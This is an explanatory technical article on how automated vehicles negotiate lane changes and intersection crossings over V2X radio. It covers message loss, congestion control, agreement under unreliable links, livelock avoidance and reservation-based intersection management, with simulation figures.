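The obvious partner for the requesting car is the car directly behind the gap, and the group's earlier studies allowed no other. But if that car is much faster, it would have to brake too hard, so the requesting car could only wait.

*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* lets the requesting car consider up to four cars behind it in the target lane. It checks the nearest first and moves on to the next one back only if that car couldn't help. If it chooses the second, the first car drives past, the second slows down, and the requesting car moves into the space between them. The messages and the braking are the same whichever car it chooses.

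The simulated highway was 5 kilometers long with three lanes in each direction, and a fifth of the vehicles were trucks. The nearest car was the partner in 70–80% of the negotiations, and the second nearest in 20–30%. The third nearest was the partner in about 0.5%, and the fourth never took part. When Molina-Masegosa and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle in the right lane, the third car's share rose to about 1%.

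The pattern is plausible because a gap that opens two or three cars back rarely reaches the requesting car in time. With 25 vehicles per kilometer of lane, cars are on average 40 meters apart, and a lane moving 30 km/h faster than its neighbor gains only about 42 meters in 5 seconds.

The extra choice did not lower the success rate, so the number of successful lane changes rose almost in proportion to the number of requests. Negotiations with the second car also began earlier. A requesting car needs to check only two neighbors to get nearly all of the benefit.

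### How often negotiations succeed

The 2024 study sorted every negotiation by how it ended. The desired speed was around 120 km/h for cars and 80 km/h for trucks, and varied by up to 20% for each vehicle.

| Vehicles per kilometer of lane | Lane change succeeded | Partner was already busy | Lost messages ended the negotiation | Agreed, but not carried out as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.3% | 9.2% | 0.05% | 28.4% |
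| 15 | 54.8% | 8.3% | 0.06% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 43.1% | 14.1% | 0.08% | 42.7% |
| 25 | 27.0% | 24.9% | 0.08% | 48.0% |

Most failures happened after both cars had agreed, and the radio almost never caused them. Other vehicles braked or changed lanes in ways that the requesting car had not predicted, and the gap did not become usable before the timeout. In a few cases, the requesting car moved to a different lane instead. The number of successful lane changes per vehicle still rose with traffic density, because cars requested help far more often.

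Most of the remaining failures happened because the car being asked for help was busy. In dense traffic, several nearby cars often try to change lanes at the same time, and the protocol lets a car help only one of them. A rejected car could ask again immediately, which inflated the failure count.

The group's later simulations avoid this problem by forbidding negotiations within 400 or 500 meters of one another. At 25 vehicles per kilometer in each lane, about 75 vehicles on a three-lane carriageway are within 500 meters of a given car, and a single negotiating pair prevents all of them from starting another negotiation. The simulations therefore achieve their high success rates under a restriction that would waste many opportunities to negotiate on a real road. It is also unclear how cars would enforce the restriction, since each would need to know about negotiations half a kilometer away.

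In the later study comparing predicted and shared intentions, sharing raised successful lane changes only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour at 15 vehicles per kilometer, while failed attempts fell from 3.1 to 0.7. The main benefit in this lighter traffic was therefore that cars made fewer requests for help they could not use. At 25 vehicles per kilometer, successful lane changes rose more clearly, from 5.1 to 6.2.

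Molina-Masegosa and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stationary vehicle in the right lane, which forced every car behind it to change lanes. When cars shared their intentions, the success rate for lane changes rose from 55% to 85% at the lower density and from 47% to 79% at the higher one. Successful lane changes also happened closer to the planned time.

### How often to broadcast a plan

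Broadcasting plans more often improves predictions but takes up more radio time. The messages are also large. In the group's simulations, a message with a planned trajectory is 329 bytes, and adding a requested trajectory brings it to 608 bytes.

In 2023 the group compared three rules for when a vehicle should send messages. The simplest was to broadcast ten times a second regardless of traffic. Under the second, called Risk, a vehicle sent ten messages a second whenever two vehicles in the same or adjacent lanes were less than 3 seconds from drawing level, and one a second otherwise. Under the third, called Tracking Trajectories, a vehicle sent a message when its plan had moved more than 1.5 meters from the one it last broadcast, or when a second had passed since its last message. Because a lane is about 3.5 meters wide, any newly planned lane change triggered a message. Under all three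 rules, a vehicle that was negotiating could send ten messages a second.

Tracking Trajectories needed only one message a second 95% of the time. With 40 vehicles per kilometer of lane, the channel load (the share of time a car senses that the radio channel is busy) was 67% under constant broadcasting, 64% under Risk and 12% under Tracking Trajectories.

Cars reached agreement fastest under Tracking Trajectories, even though their information about each other was older. With fewer broadcasts, fewer radio messages collided, so requests and answers got through sooner. These simulations assumed that every car accepts every request, so they tested the radio link but not whether cars would cooperate. The group has used Tracking Trajectories in its later work.

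### What happens when messages get lost

Most V2X messages are broadcasts, and radio broadcasts usually have no built-in acknowledgment. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) explains that in cellular V2X, a car can transmit a message up to 32 times but gets no acknowledgment for a broadcast. The lane-change protocol therefore has to provide its own acknowledgments, and it repeats every message in case some are lost.

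In theory, repeating a request is very effective. If each message has an independent 50% chance of being lost, all ten requests in a one-second window fail with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A half-second window has only five requests, which all fail with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

But a complete negotiation needs a request, a response and a confirmation to arrive one after another. If each step takes at least one 100-millisecond slot, at least three of the ten slots must deliver a message. With 50% loss, the negotiation fails about 5% of the time in ten slots and half of the time in five. With 20% loss, it fails less than 0.01% of the time in ten slots and about 6% in five. The shorter timeout frees cars sooner, but it makes the negotiation much more likely to fail when the radio link is bad.

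These calculations assume that losing one message doesn't make losing the next more likely, which is wrong for real radio links. In cellular V2X, a car listens for a transmission slot that its neighbors don't seem to be using, then keeps that slot for a series of messages. *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication* (2023) explains that if two cars choose the same slot at almost the same time, their messages keep colliding until one car picks a new slot. Sending a message ten times in that slot may therefore be little better than sending it once.

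Obstacles also cause runs of losses. According to *Line-of-Sight Obstruction Analysis for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Network Simulations in a Two-Lane Highway Scenario* (2013), a vehicle between sender and receiver can weaken the signal by 10 decibels, which cuts the range to about a third. A tall vehicle close to the receiver can weaken it by 20 decibels. A truck that blocks the signal now will probably still block it a tenth of a second later, so *A Measurement Based Multilink Shadowing Model for V2V Network Simulations* (2017) treats obstruction on highways as persisting over time.

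Cars that negotiate a lane change are close together, so obstacles disrupt their radio messages less than those between distant cars. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues consider a congested channel the more likely cause of several lost messages in a row. Their simulations never congested the channel, and the tiny loss figures in the table above apply to a channel with little other radio traffic. On a real road, maneuver messages would share the channel with status messages and with reports of what each car's sensors detect. A car whose negotiation fails because the channel is too busy will probably try again, which adds to the load.

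### How congestion control affects a negotiation

Cars prevent the channel from filling up by limiting their own transmissions. In ETSI's adaptive scheme, each car regularly measures the channel load and adjusts the share of time in which it may transmit:

new share = (1 − α) × old share + β × (target load − measured load)

Here α and β are constants that determine how quickly the system reacts and where it settles. The target load is 68%. When the share stops changing, the old and new values are equal and the formula reduces to

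share = (β / α) × (target load − measured load)

Cars that measure the same load and use the same constants end up with the same share. The load always settles somewhat below the target, because the share would be zero at the target.

Equal shares of airtime are fair between cars, but they give a car in the middle of a lane change no more than one that drives alone with nothing to arrange. Sepulcre, Tortosa-Garcia and Gozalvez (2026), in *Demand- and Priority-Aware Adaptive Congestion Control for Heterogeneous V2X Service Requirements*, propose making β proportional to what a car needs to send, and cutting low-priority services first across all cars. In their simulation of 60 vehicles, the highest-priority service kept all the capacity it needed, and the lowest-priority one had to stop transmitting. They tested generic services, status messages and sensor reports. Maneuver messages would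 benefit in the same way only if the standards gave them a high priority.

How a car reduces its transmissions matters as much as how much it reduces them. Its radio can discard messages that exceed the limit, or the software that writes the messages can produce fewer of them. The other car cannot distinguish a discarded response from one lost in transmission. In the group's 2023 simulations, ETSI's older and stricter scheme discarded more than 40% of messages under constant broadcasting and Risk at 30 vehicles per kilometer of lane. As density rose from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometer, the average time to agreement under this scheme grew by about 170%. With Tracking Trajectories, the time did not grow, because the cars stayed below the limit. The group therefore recommends limiting messages in the software that writes them, which delays messages instead of discarding them.

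In cellular V2X, each car compares its own use of the channel with a limit that depends on the load over the last 100 milliseconds. *MCS Adaptation within the Cellular V2X Sidelink* (2021) examines cars that stay within this limit by packing the same data into a shorter transmission. This saves airtime but makes the signal harder to decode at a distance.

### When the two cars disagree about the agreement

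Losing the confirmation message causes the most trouble. Suppose the requesting car receives a response and enters execution, but none of its confirmations reach the cooperating car. When the negotiation timeout expires, the cooperating car drops the plan and goes back to sharing its intentions. The requesting car still treats the maneuver as agreed and waits for a gap that the cooperating car is not opening.

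In the first version of the protocol, this mismatch lasted until the requesting car detected it from its partner's next ordinary message, and such messages can be a second apart. The reverse could happen at the end of a maneuver. The requesting car changed lanes and moved on, while its partner stayed in execution, unavailable to other cars, until it received a message that the maneuver was over.

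The group's remedies for the mismatch are the status messages and two rules. A car must leave execution as soon as its partner sends anything that does not belong to the maneuver, and it must answer any maneuver message within 100 milliseconds, even if it only has an ordinary message to send. Together, these remedies shorten the mismatch to a fraction of a second on a good channel. They cannot rule it out, because the message that would end it can also get lost.

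More receipts would not help, as a problem about two generals shows. The generals are on separate hills and can win only if they attack together, but their messengers may be captured on the way. The first general proposes a time but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a receipt but will not attack without knowing that the receipt arrived, and so on. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalizing the problem in 1978 and calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

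Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough:

1. With no messages delivered, the second general does not know about the plan, so a guaranteed joint attack is impossible.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
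3. The generals must always attack together, so the receiver has to attack even if the last message does not arrive.
4. The last message then makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption.

Random choices can reduce the chance of disagreement but not remove it. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone, 2014) applies a known result to vehicles. After *r* rounds of messages, the probability of disagreement is at least 1/(*r* + 1), or about 9% for ten rounds. This is much higher than the 0.1% calculated earlier because it assumes the worst possible pattern of message losses, while the earlier figure assumes that losses occur at random.

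Morales-Ponce and colleagues respond by limiting how long a disagreement can last. In their protocol, cars exchange messages in fixed rounds. A car that misses any message in a round switches to a default behavior and warns the others. A car that does not receive this warning has itself missed a message, so it switches too. All cars are therefore back in the same mode after at most one round. In a platoon, where cars follow each other closely, the default is ordinary adaptive cruise control with a longer gap.

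In simulations with about 14% of messages lost, groups of at least four cars cooperated fully more than 98% of the time when rounds lasted 260 milliseconds or longer. Shorter rounds end a disagreement sooner, but cars fall back on the default more often because they have fewer chances to repeat a message.

### Why the gap matters more than the message

A lane change avoids the generals' problem because the two cars do not have to act at the same moment. The cooperating car brakes first, and the requesting car changes lanes only once the gap is large enough and the move is safe. It can measure the gap with its own cameras and radar, even if the last confirmation never arrives.

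A disagreement therefore wastes time but does not put two cars in the same place. If only the requesting car treats the maneuver as agreed, no gap opens and that car stays in its lane. If only the cooperating car does, it brakes gently for a second and leaves a gap that no one uses.

The cooperating car might still stop cooperating and speed up again just as the other begins to move over. This is less likely because both cars calculate the same execution timeout. The requesting car still needs enough margin to be safe if its partner returns to its old speed, and the cooperating car has to react to a vehicle entering its lane, as it would without any radio. The group's simulations measure how many lane changes succeed, so the case for safety depends more on this reasoning than on their results.

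### A different protocol and a test with real cars

*AutoMCM* (Mizutani, Tsukada and Esaki, 2021) describes a protocol from the University of Tokyo in which cars share their plans only when another car needs them. A car that wants to change lanes announces this to all nearby cars, and each replies with its planned trajectory. The first car then picks one neighbor, calculates a slower trajectory for it and sends this as a "prescription". The neighbor checks whether the trajectory is safe and may decline it, in which case the first car calculates another. The protocol has seven message types in all, including ones that end the maneuver, cancel it or acknowledge receipt.

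This saves airtime when cars are not negotiating, because a message with a trajectory was more than ten times the size of a status message. However, a car does not know its neighbors' plans when it decides whether to send a request. During the maneuver, both cars monitor each other's status messages, and if these stop arriving, each returns to driving on its own.

The team linked four computers running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and simulated a lane change on a straight road in Tokyo. Over about 260 meters, coordination reduced travel time by 15% at 30 km/h and by 28% at 50 km/h. Much of this gain arose because, without coordination, the simulated cars detected the conflict only after the lane change had begun, then braked sharply and stopped. Coordination would save less time with a driving system that detected conflicts earlier.

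The tests with deliberate message loss are more informative. A car resent each message every 0.1 seconds until it received an acknowledgment or reached a timeout. When the timeout left no time to resend, journeys became much slower once 10% of messages were lost. With a one-second timeout, the same slowdown began at 60% loss, and with two seconds, at 70%. Raising the timeout from one second to two therefore helped little, and Mizutani and colleagues point out that a longer timeout also gives traffic more time to change. The computers communicated over a wired network, so the tests did not cover a crowded radio channel or long runs of losses.

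In January 2026, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* reported cut-in tests with real cars. The cooperating car had a level 3 system, which drives by itself under certain conditions but can ask a human to take over. During the negotiation, ordinary status messages supplied both cars' positions and speeds. The tests show that an automated highway system can negotiate in real time using messages from ETSI's draft standard. However, they involved two cooperative cars on a proving ground, without the changing traffic and already busy potential partners that caused most failures in the simulations.

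## How protocols stop negotiations from repeating without result

Every attempt under the lane-change protocol ends in either a lane change or a timeout, but the protocol does not limit the number of attempts. A car whose request fails is usually in much the same position a second later and still has the same reason to change lanes, so it sends another request. If the cars keep repeating requests and none completes its maneuver, they are in livelock, even though every message they send may be correct.

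### How a negotiation can cycle

In the simplest case, two cars want the same gap. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) examines this case with a model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events in a simplified model. Cars A and B drive almost level with each other, separated by an empty lane that both want to enter. Each car first claims the space it wants, much as a driver sets a turn signal, and moves over only if its claim overlaps with no other car's claim or position. If there is an overlap, it must withdraw the claim at once.

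The model checker confirmed that this rule prevents collisions. It also found no deadlock, since some car can always take another step. But it found a run in which A and B claim the lane, detect the overlap, withdraw and claim the lane again, forever.

A single car can also keep repeating the same request. In the 2024 simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, a car could ask a busy neighbor again immediately, and it typically kept asking until the neighbor was free or the traffic changed. At the highest traffic density, 11.8% of all attempts failed because the neighbor was seeking help for a maneuver of its own, and another 13.1% failed because the neighbor was already helping another car.

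Counterproposals are another source of cycles. In ETSI's roundabout example, a car whose request fails prepares a new one, either for different vehicles or better suited to the same ones. *A Survey on Cooperative Architectures and Maneuvers for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Häfner, Bajpai and colleagues, 2021) treats several rounds of proposals and feedback as a normal part of negotiation.

*CVIP*, by Häfner, Jiru and colleagues, presents the Complex Vehicular Interactions Protocol, which uses such rounds to negotiate maneuvers with any number of participants. The requesting vehicle proposes a part for each participant. The others agree, report that they cannot take part, or suggest changes such as a different start time. The requesting vehicle then sends an adjusted proposal to the vehicles that are willing and able, and this repeats until nobody reports an error or wants a change.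 Suggested changes could prolong the negotiation forever, but refusals cannot, because each one removes a vehicle from a finite list.

A protocol can force two cars to reach agreement by setting a minimum concession for each round. Suppose the cars disagree by 3 seconds about when a maneuver should start. If they halve the difference in every round, it falls to 1.5 seconds, then 0.75, and never reaches zero. If each round must reduce the difference by at least half a second, they agree after at most six rounds. A car that cannot make the minimum concession has to leave the negotiation.

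### When both cars slow down

ETSI's fallback for a persistent conflict applies to every vehicle, whatever its priority, and typically means slowing down. Whether this helps depends on how much each car slows. For example, a highway car 60 meters from a merge point and a ramp car 76 meters from it, both traveling at 20 meters per second, would arrive after 3.0 and 3.8 seconds. If the highway car requires a margin of one full second, it detects a conflict, because the two arrivals are only 0.8 seconds apart.

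If both cars slow to 10 meters per second, they arrive after 6.0 and 7.6 seconds (ignoring the time they spend braking). The margin has doubled and the conflict is gone. But if the ramp car slows only to 12.7 meters per second, both arrive after 6 seconds and the conflict is worse than before. Two cars that were going to arrive at the same time will still arrive together if they slow equally, only later. The conflict persists, so the fallback applies again, and both cars can end up stationary.

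Once the fallback has stopped both cars, their planned trajectories no longer conflict, but ETSI's rules don't specify which car should drive on first. If each waits for the other to move, they are in deadlock. If both set off together, the conflict returns and they slow down again, which is livelock.

According to ETSI, traffic law applies when cooperation fails. This resolves the ramp case because the highway car has priority and can go first, provided its software resumes driving while the ramp car is stopped beside the merge point. Traffic law does not resolve other cases, such as two cars with equal rights to the same gap in a middle lane, or four cars at a crossing that must each give way to the car on its right.

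### Who was first when two messages cross

When two cars want the same space in the middle lane, ETSI's tie-break gives it to the car that first sends its intent and planned trajectory. Suppose the left car sends its message at 0 milliseconds and the right car at 40, and each message takes 60 milliseconds to arrive and be processed. Each car then sends its own message before it receives the other's. If each car judges by the order in which its own radio sent and received the messages, both conclude that they were first. Both plan to merge, neither has priority, and the fallback slows them both.

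The rule works better if each message carries its sending time and both cars compare those times. Then both compare 0 with 40, and the left car wins. The clocks don't have to be accurate, because both cars compare the same two numbers. If the left car's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, its message carries the time 50 and the right car wins, which is unfair, but both cars still agree on the result.

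If both messages have the same time, the cars need another criterion. In *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019), the vehicle with the lower identification number wins. A message may also get lost. If the right car never receives the left car's message, it plans to merge because it has nothing to compare, while the left car also plans to merge because its own message was earlier. Repeating the message makes this less likely, and the cars' sensors have to prevent a collision if it still happens.

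Ranking cars only by identification number would avoid the need for clocks, but a car with a high number would lose every contest. European vehicles change their radio identifiers from time to time, so the same car would not always lose. However, a change in the middle of a negotiation could reverse the order. The identifier does little harm if it is used only to break ties between equal times.

The protocol of Casimiro and colleagues also favors vehicles that have waited longer. A vehicle keeps the time of its first request through all its retries, so its request counts as older than any newcomer's. This works only if vehicles report the true times. A manufacturer could also exploit any rule that favors the first sender by having its cars announce lane changes long before they need them.

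### Random delays

Schwammberger broke the livelock between A and B by making each car wait a variable time of one to four units after withdrawing a claim. Further checks showed that both cars eventually change lanes. Many communication systems use random delays for the same purpose, and their effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose each car picks one of *k* equally likely delays, and the car with the shorter delay sends its request in time for the other to hold back. Whatever the first car picks, the second picks the same with a probability of 1/*k*. If they tie, they pick again. The probability that they are still tied after *n* rounds is

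(1/*k*)ⁿ

With eight delays and three rounds, that is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. On average, the cars need only 8/7 rounds, or about 1.14.

More choices make ties rarer but waits longer. If the delays are 100 milliseconds apart, starting at zero, the trade-off looks like this:

| Possible delays | Tied after one round | Tied after three rounds | Longest delay in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1 s |
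| 4 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.3 s |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.7 s |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.02% | 1.5 s |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 50 meters in 1.5 seconds, and the gap it wanted may have closed by then.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that the earlier request always arrives. If a fifth of these requests are lost, a round with eight possible delays fails 30% of the time (12.5% from ties and 17.5% from losses). Three rounds in a row then fail 2.7% of the time, about fourteen times as often as they would if no requests were lost.

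Second, it covers only two cars. When four cars compete, one has to draw a shorter delay than all the others to win. With eight possible delays, a round produces no winner 23% of the time. If all four cars draw again after each failure, there is still no winner after three rounds 1.3% of the time.

The cars also have to choose their random delays independently. Two cars with the same software and the same starting value for their random number generators would pick identical delays every time. Even with good random numbers, no number of rounds guarantees a result, so the protocol still has to specify when the cars give up and use a fallback.

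Random delays don't make the outcome fair, either. Schwammberger points out that one car could win arbitrarily more often than the other, and suggests that a car that has won often enough should let the other go first.

### Limits on time, rounds and partners

A timeout releases vehicles from a negotiation that is making no progress, but it can also expire while an agreement is still needed. The original version of the protocol by Casimiro and colleagues gave a vehicle permission to cross a junction for a preset time. If the vehicle had to stop halfway, its permission ran out, and the protocol could let another vehicle enter while the first was still in the junction.

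The revised version has no such timer. A vehicle announces that it has left the junction, and the others also check its position in case the announcement gets lost. As a result, a vehicle that breaks down in the junction keeps its permission indefinitely. Casimiro and colleagues exclude permanent breakdowns from their model, but they suggest that an extension could detect a faulty vehicle and start a recovery procedure.

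Cars can also use timeouts to avoid sending repeated requests to a busy neighbor. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues propose that both cars in a maneuver broadcast its execution timeout, so that others can wait until then before asking. But the timeout is the latest possible end of the maneuver, so a car that waits for it may miss several seconds in which its neighbor was free. If several cars are waiting for the same neighbor, they will also all ask at the same moment unless they add a random delay.

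Instead of repeating a failed request, a car can ask another vehicle. In the multi-target version by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the requesting car considers vehicles further back if the nearest one cannot help. This avoids repetition only when another suitable vehicle exists, and their simulations rarely had more than two candidates.

The simplest way to stop counterproposals from cycling is to cap the number of rounds. A timeout does this indirectly. If each message takes 100 milliseconds, a one-second timeout allows five rounds of proposal and answer, so the six-round negotiation in the earlier example would time out before it finished. A low cap ends some negotiations that would have reached agreement in one more round.

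*Negotiation of Cooperative Maneuvers for Automated Vehicles* (Heß, Lattarulo and Pérez, 2019) describes a protocol that limits each negotiation to one round. A vehicle broadcasts a request for a moving stretch of lane, which it describes by a start and end time, a position, a length and a speed. Other vehicles either commit to keeping out of that space or don't reply. The requesting vehicle treats silence as a refusal and predicts the silent vehicle's movements accordingly. A lost reply can therefore make the requesting vehicle too cautious, but it cannot create a false agreement.

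A test of single-round negotiation on a German proving ground used a Renault Twizy and a Volkswagen Passat that different organizations had equipped with different software. The Passat was behind the slower Twizy and needed to move in front of it before an obstacle blocked the Passat's lane. In all ten runs, the Twizy committed to the maneuver and braked to make room. It took 0.47 seconds on average to reply, and the reservation began 5.8 seconds after the request. One round was enough for this maneuver, but the cars never made competing requests. A single round also doesn't prevent livelock, since a vehicle can follow a failed request with a new one.

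Heß and colleagues add a rule against chains of requests. In ETSI's overtaking example, a car in the middle lane can ask a car in the left lane for room before it answers the car on its right. Under the rule, the middle car has to answer first and may then send its own request to reduce the burden of its commitment. Häfner and colleagues also discourage chains in CVIP, because each further request delays the maneuver. Without chains, no vehicle's answer has to wait for another vehicle's, but a vehicle may refuse a request that it could have accepted with a third vehicle's help.

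Most of these designs also limit how many negotiations can overlap. In the lane-change protocol, a car takes part in only one at a time, so it cannot reserve the same space for two others. However, this means a large share of requests fail because the neighbor is busy.

The later simulations go further by requiring a minimum distance of 400 or 500 meters between negotiations, so that cars that might compete for a gap don't negotiate at the same time. This removes the most obvious cause of livelock from the simulations, but it also keeps many cars from negotiating. On a real road, the rule would also need its own tie-break, because two cars 300 meters apart could each find the channel free of other negotiations, send their requests at the same moment, and then both withdraw.

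### Canceling a maneuver and asking again

Cancellation helps avoid wasted time, but it can also create a new cycle. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues present and simulate the first complete design of the cancellation procedure. The requesting car can cancel during negotiation or execution. It sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds until its partner answers with an ordinary message or the execution timeout expires. The partner leaves the maneuver as soon as it receives a cancellation and abandons any braking it had planned. The requesting car's driving does not change.

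A car cancels when it no longer has a reason to change lanes, for example because its own lane has sped up. It used the same test when deciding to ask for help, so the two decisions are consistent. However, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues note that the reason can disappear and return shortly afterwards.

The researchers simulated the same kind of highway as in their other studies, with 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometer of lane, and ran each configuration 20 times for 200 seconds. The simulated cars predicted traffic with a method that gives an upper bound on accuracy, so real cars would probably misjudge more situations and cancel more maneuvers by mistake.

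Cancellation halved the average duration of unsuccessful attempts. Cars were free again sooner, and the number of attempts rose by 20–30% at medium and high densities. Successful lane changes rose by only 5–7%, at densities between 20 and 35 vehicles per kilometer of lane. Attempts that failed without being canceled fell to about a third of the number in the runs without cancellation, but the canceled attempts alone outnumbered all the failures in those runs.

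If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, increasing attempts by 25% and successes by 6% gives 125 attempts and 53 successes, a net gain of three lane changes from 25 extra attempts. At any starting success rate, these increases mean that an extra attempt adds, on average, only about a quarter as many successes as an original one. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues conclude that many of the extra attempts were probably canceled too, and that the rules for starting and canceling need improvement.

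This resembles livelock because a car can ask to change lanes, cancel when it no longer has a reason to, and ask again when the reason returns, all within a few seconds. Each cycle produces messages and perhaps some braking, but no lane change. However, the results don't show whether this happened, because they give total attempts for all vehicles, not attempts per car. The simulation allowed only one negotiation within 500 meters, so an early cancellation also let other cars nearby start theirs, and many of the extra attempts may have been those cars' first. Successful lane changes also increased, so the traffic as a whole was making progress. Finding out whether some cars were in livelock would require counting how many times in a row the same car asked and canceled before it changed lanes.

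If repeated cancellations turn out to be common, a car could cancel a request only after the reason for it has been absent for, say, half a second, and wait a little before asking again. That would filter out brief fluctuations but lose some of the time that cancellation saves.

### Guarantees for groups of vehicles

Few negotiation protocols for more than two vehicles have a proof that they make progress. Casimiro and colleagues give the most explicit one, for a protocol that handles junctions where traffic rules set the basic priorities. Before crossing, a vehicle requests permission from every higher-priority vehicle that could reach the junction in time. A cloud service keeps the list of these vehicles up to date. The requesting vehicle may enter only if all of them grant permission. If one denies it, or an answer does not arrive in time, the requesting vehicle releases the others from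 any permission they gave and tries again after a short wait.

When two vehicles have requests for permission pending with each other, the one with the later request withdraws it, releases every vehicle it had asked, and can grant the other's request. It asks again once the other vehicle has left the junction. This removes the hold-and-wait condition for deadlock, because no vehicle keeps permissions while it waits for a competitor.

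The progress theorem has two main conditions. Every message has to arrive within a fixed maximum delay, and each approach to the junction must repeatedly get a clear opportunity, a period in which no vehicle with higher priority is close enough to matter. The proof then goes through the states in which a vehicle can be waiting:

1. If the vehicle is waiting to retry, a timer is always running. It expires after at most twice the maximum message delay or one update interval, whichever is longer, and the vehicle starts a new request.
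2. If the vehicle has given permission to another, the clear opportunity means that the other has left. The vehicle detects this at its next update and starts a new request.
3. If the vehicle has a request in progress, its list of vehicles to ask is now empty. It ignores any old refusals at its next update and enters the junction.

The clear opportunity to cross has to last longer than the time the vehicle needs to drive across plus the retry timer and two update intervals. If the maximum delay and the update interval are both 100 milliseconds, the timer and the two intervals add up to 0.4 seconds.

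The theorem rules out the danger that lost messages or leftover refusals keep a vehicle waiting at a clear junction. But the vehicle gets through in the proof because there are no other vehicles left to ask, so the proof does not show that vehicles reach agreement while others with higher priority keep arriving. When messages are late or lost, the protocol still guarantees that vehicles follow its safety rules, but not that they make progress.

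Other guarantees have similar limits. The liveness proof by Cai and colleagues assumes that the whole road network has too few cars to fill its smallest loop. Schwammberger's method does not need this assumption, but it checks specific situations, and the computing time grows quickly with each added car. One check took under 3 seconds with three cars and 1,025 seconds with four. With five, it had not finished after a day.

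The protocol of Casimiro and colleagues gives priority to older requests, but even this does not help a vehicle facing constant traffic. Before a vehicle compares the ages of two requests, it predicts when each vehicle would be in the junction and refuses if the times overlap. A car waiting to turn left across a busy main road can therefore have the oldest request and still be refused every time it asks.

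## Intersections run by a reservation manager

At a busy junction, a vehicle that needs permission from every competing vehicle may never get it. A computer installed at the junction can instead decide for everyone. Dresner and Stone proposed such a computer, the intersection manager, in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) and developed the design further in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). Under Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM), vehicles exchange messages only with the manager.

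### How a car books its crossing

An approaching car sends the manager a request and may not enter the intersection without a confirmation. The request gives the time, speed and lane in which the car expects to arrive, the direction it will take, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them in small time steps. If the car would touch a tile at a time another car has reserved, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which specifies when and how fast the car must arrive and how it must accelerate inside the intersection.

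Take again the four cars that all wanted to go straight on and blocked each other in the middle of a crossing. Let each quarter of the crossing be a tile 5 meters wide, and let the cars be 5 meters long and drive at 12.5 meters per second (45 km/h). Each car then occupies a tile for 0.8 seconds and enters its second tile 0.4 seconds after its first. Without safety margins, the requests might go like this:

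| Request | Car | First tile (seconds) | Second tile (seconds) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northbound | Southeast, 5.0–5.8 | Northeast, 5.4–6.2 | Confirmed |
| 2 | Westbound | Northeast, 5.5–6.3 | Northwest, 5.9–6.7 | Rejected, northeast is taken until 6.2 |
| 3 | Southbound | Northwest, 5.2–6.0 | Southwest, 5.6–6.4 | Confirmed |
| 4 | Eastbound | Southwest, 5.3–6.1 | Southeast, 5.7–6.5 | Rejected, southwest is taken from 5.6 |
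| 5 | Westbound | Northeast, 6.2–7.0 | Northwest, 6.6–7.4 | Confirmed |
| 6 | Eastbound | Southwest, 6.4–7.2 | Southeast, 6.8–7.6 | Confirmed |

The westbound car has to arrive 0.7 seconds later than planned and the eastbound car 1.1 seconds later. If they slow down early enough, no car has to stop, and all four are through the intersection by 7.6 seconds.

Under the policy Dresner and Stone call "first come, first served", a car that asks first can still cross after one that asks later, because a rejected car gets no place in a queue and has to ask again. To limit repeated requests, the manager ignores a rejected car for half the time left until its planned arrival, up to half a second. Only a car stopped at the line can therefore ask again without waiting.

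Real cars never arrive exactly on time, so the manager keeps each tile free for a short time before and after the planned crossing and adds a small fixed margin around the car. Tiles at the edge of the junction need a longer interval, for example one second, so that a fast car does not exit right behind a slow one.

Smaller tiles let more cars cross at once, but the computing work grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side. Smaller tiles can also increase delay. In Dresner and Stone's simulations of a junction with two lanes in each direction, a 3 × 3 grid caused more delay than a 2 × 2 grid because cars travelling in opposite directions had to share the middle row. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) lists other schemes that reserve the whole junction, the points where paths cross, or the space around each vehicle.

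### Early results and later exceptions

The first simulations had one lane in each direction and no turning traffic. At about one car per second, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity, while a 2 × 2 reservation grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. The 2008 version had three lanes in each direction, turning cars and a 24 × 24 grid, and its average delay reached only 0.35 seconds.

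The early simulator also produced a gradual kind of deadlock. Cars could not accelerate inside the junction, so a car that had slowed while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and occupied its tiles for longer. This made the next car slow even more. With a single tile and heavy traffic, reservations eventually became so long that the computer ran out of memory. Dresner and Stone solved the problem by letting cars accelerate as they cross and by refusing reservations for a slow crossing at constant speed.

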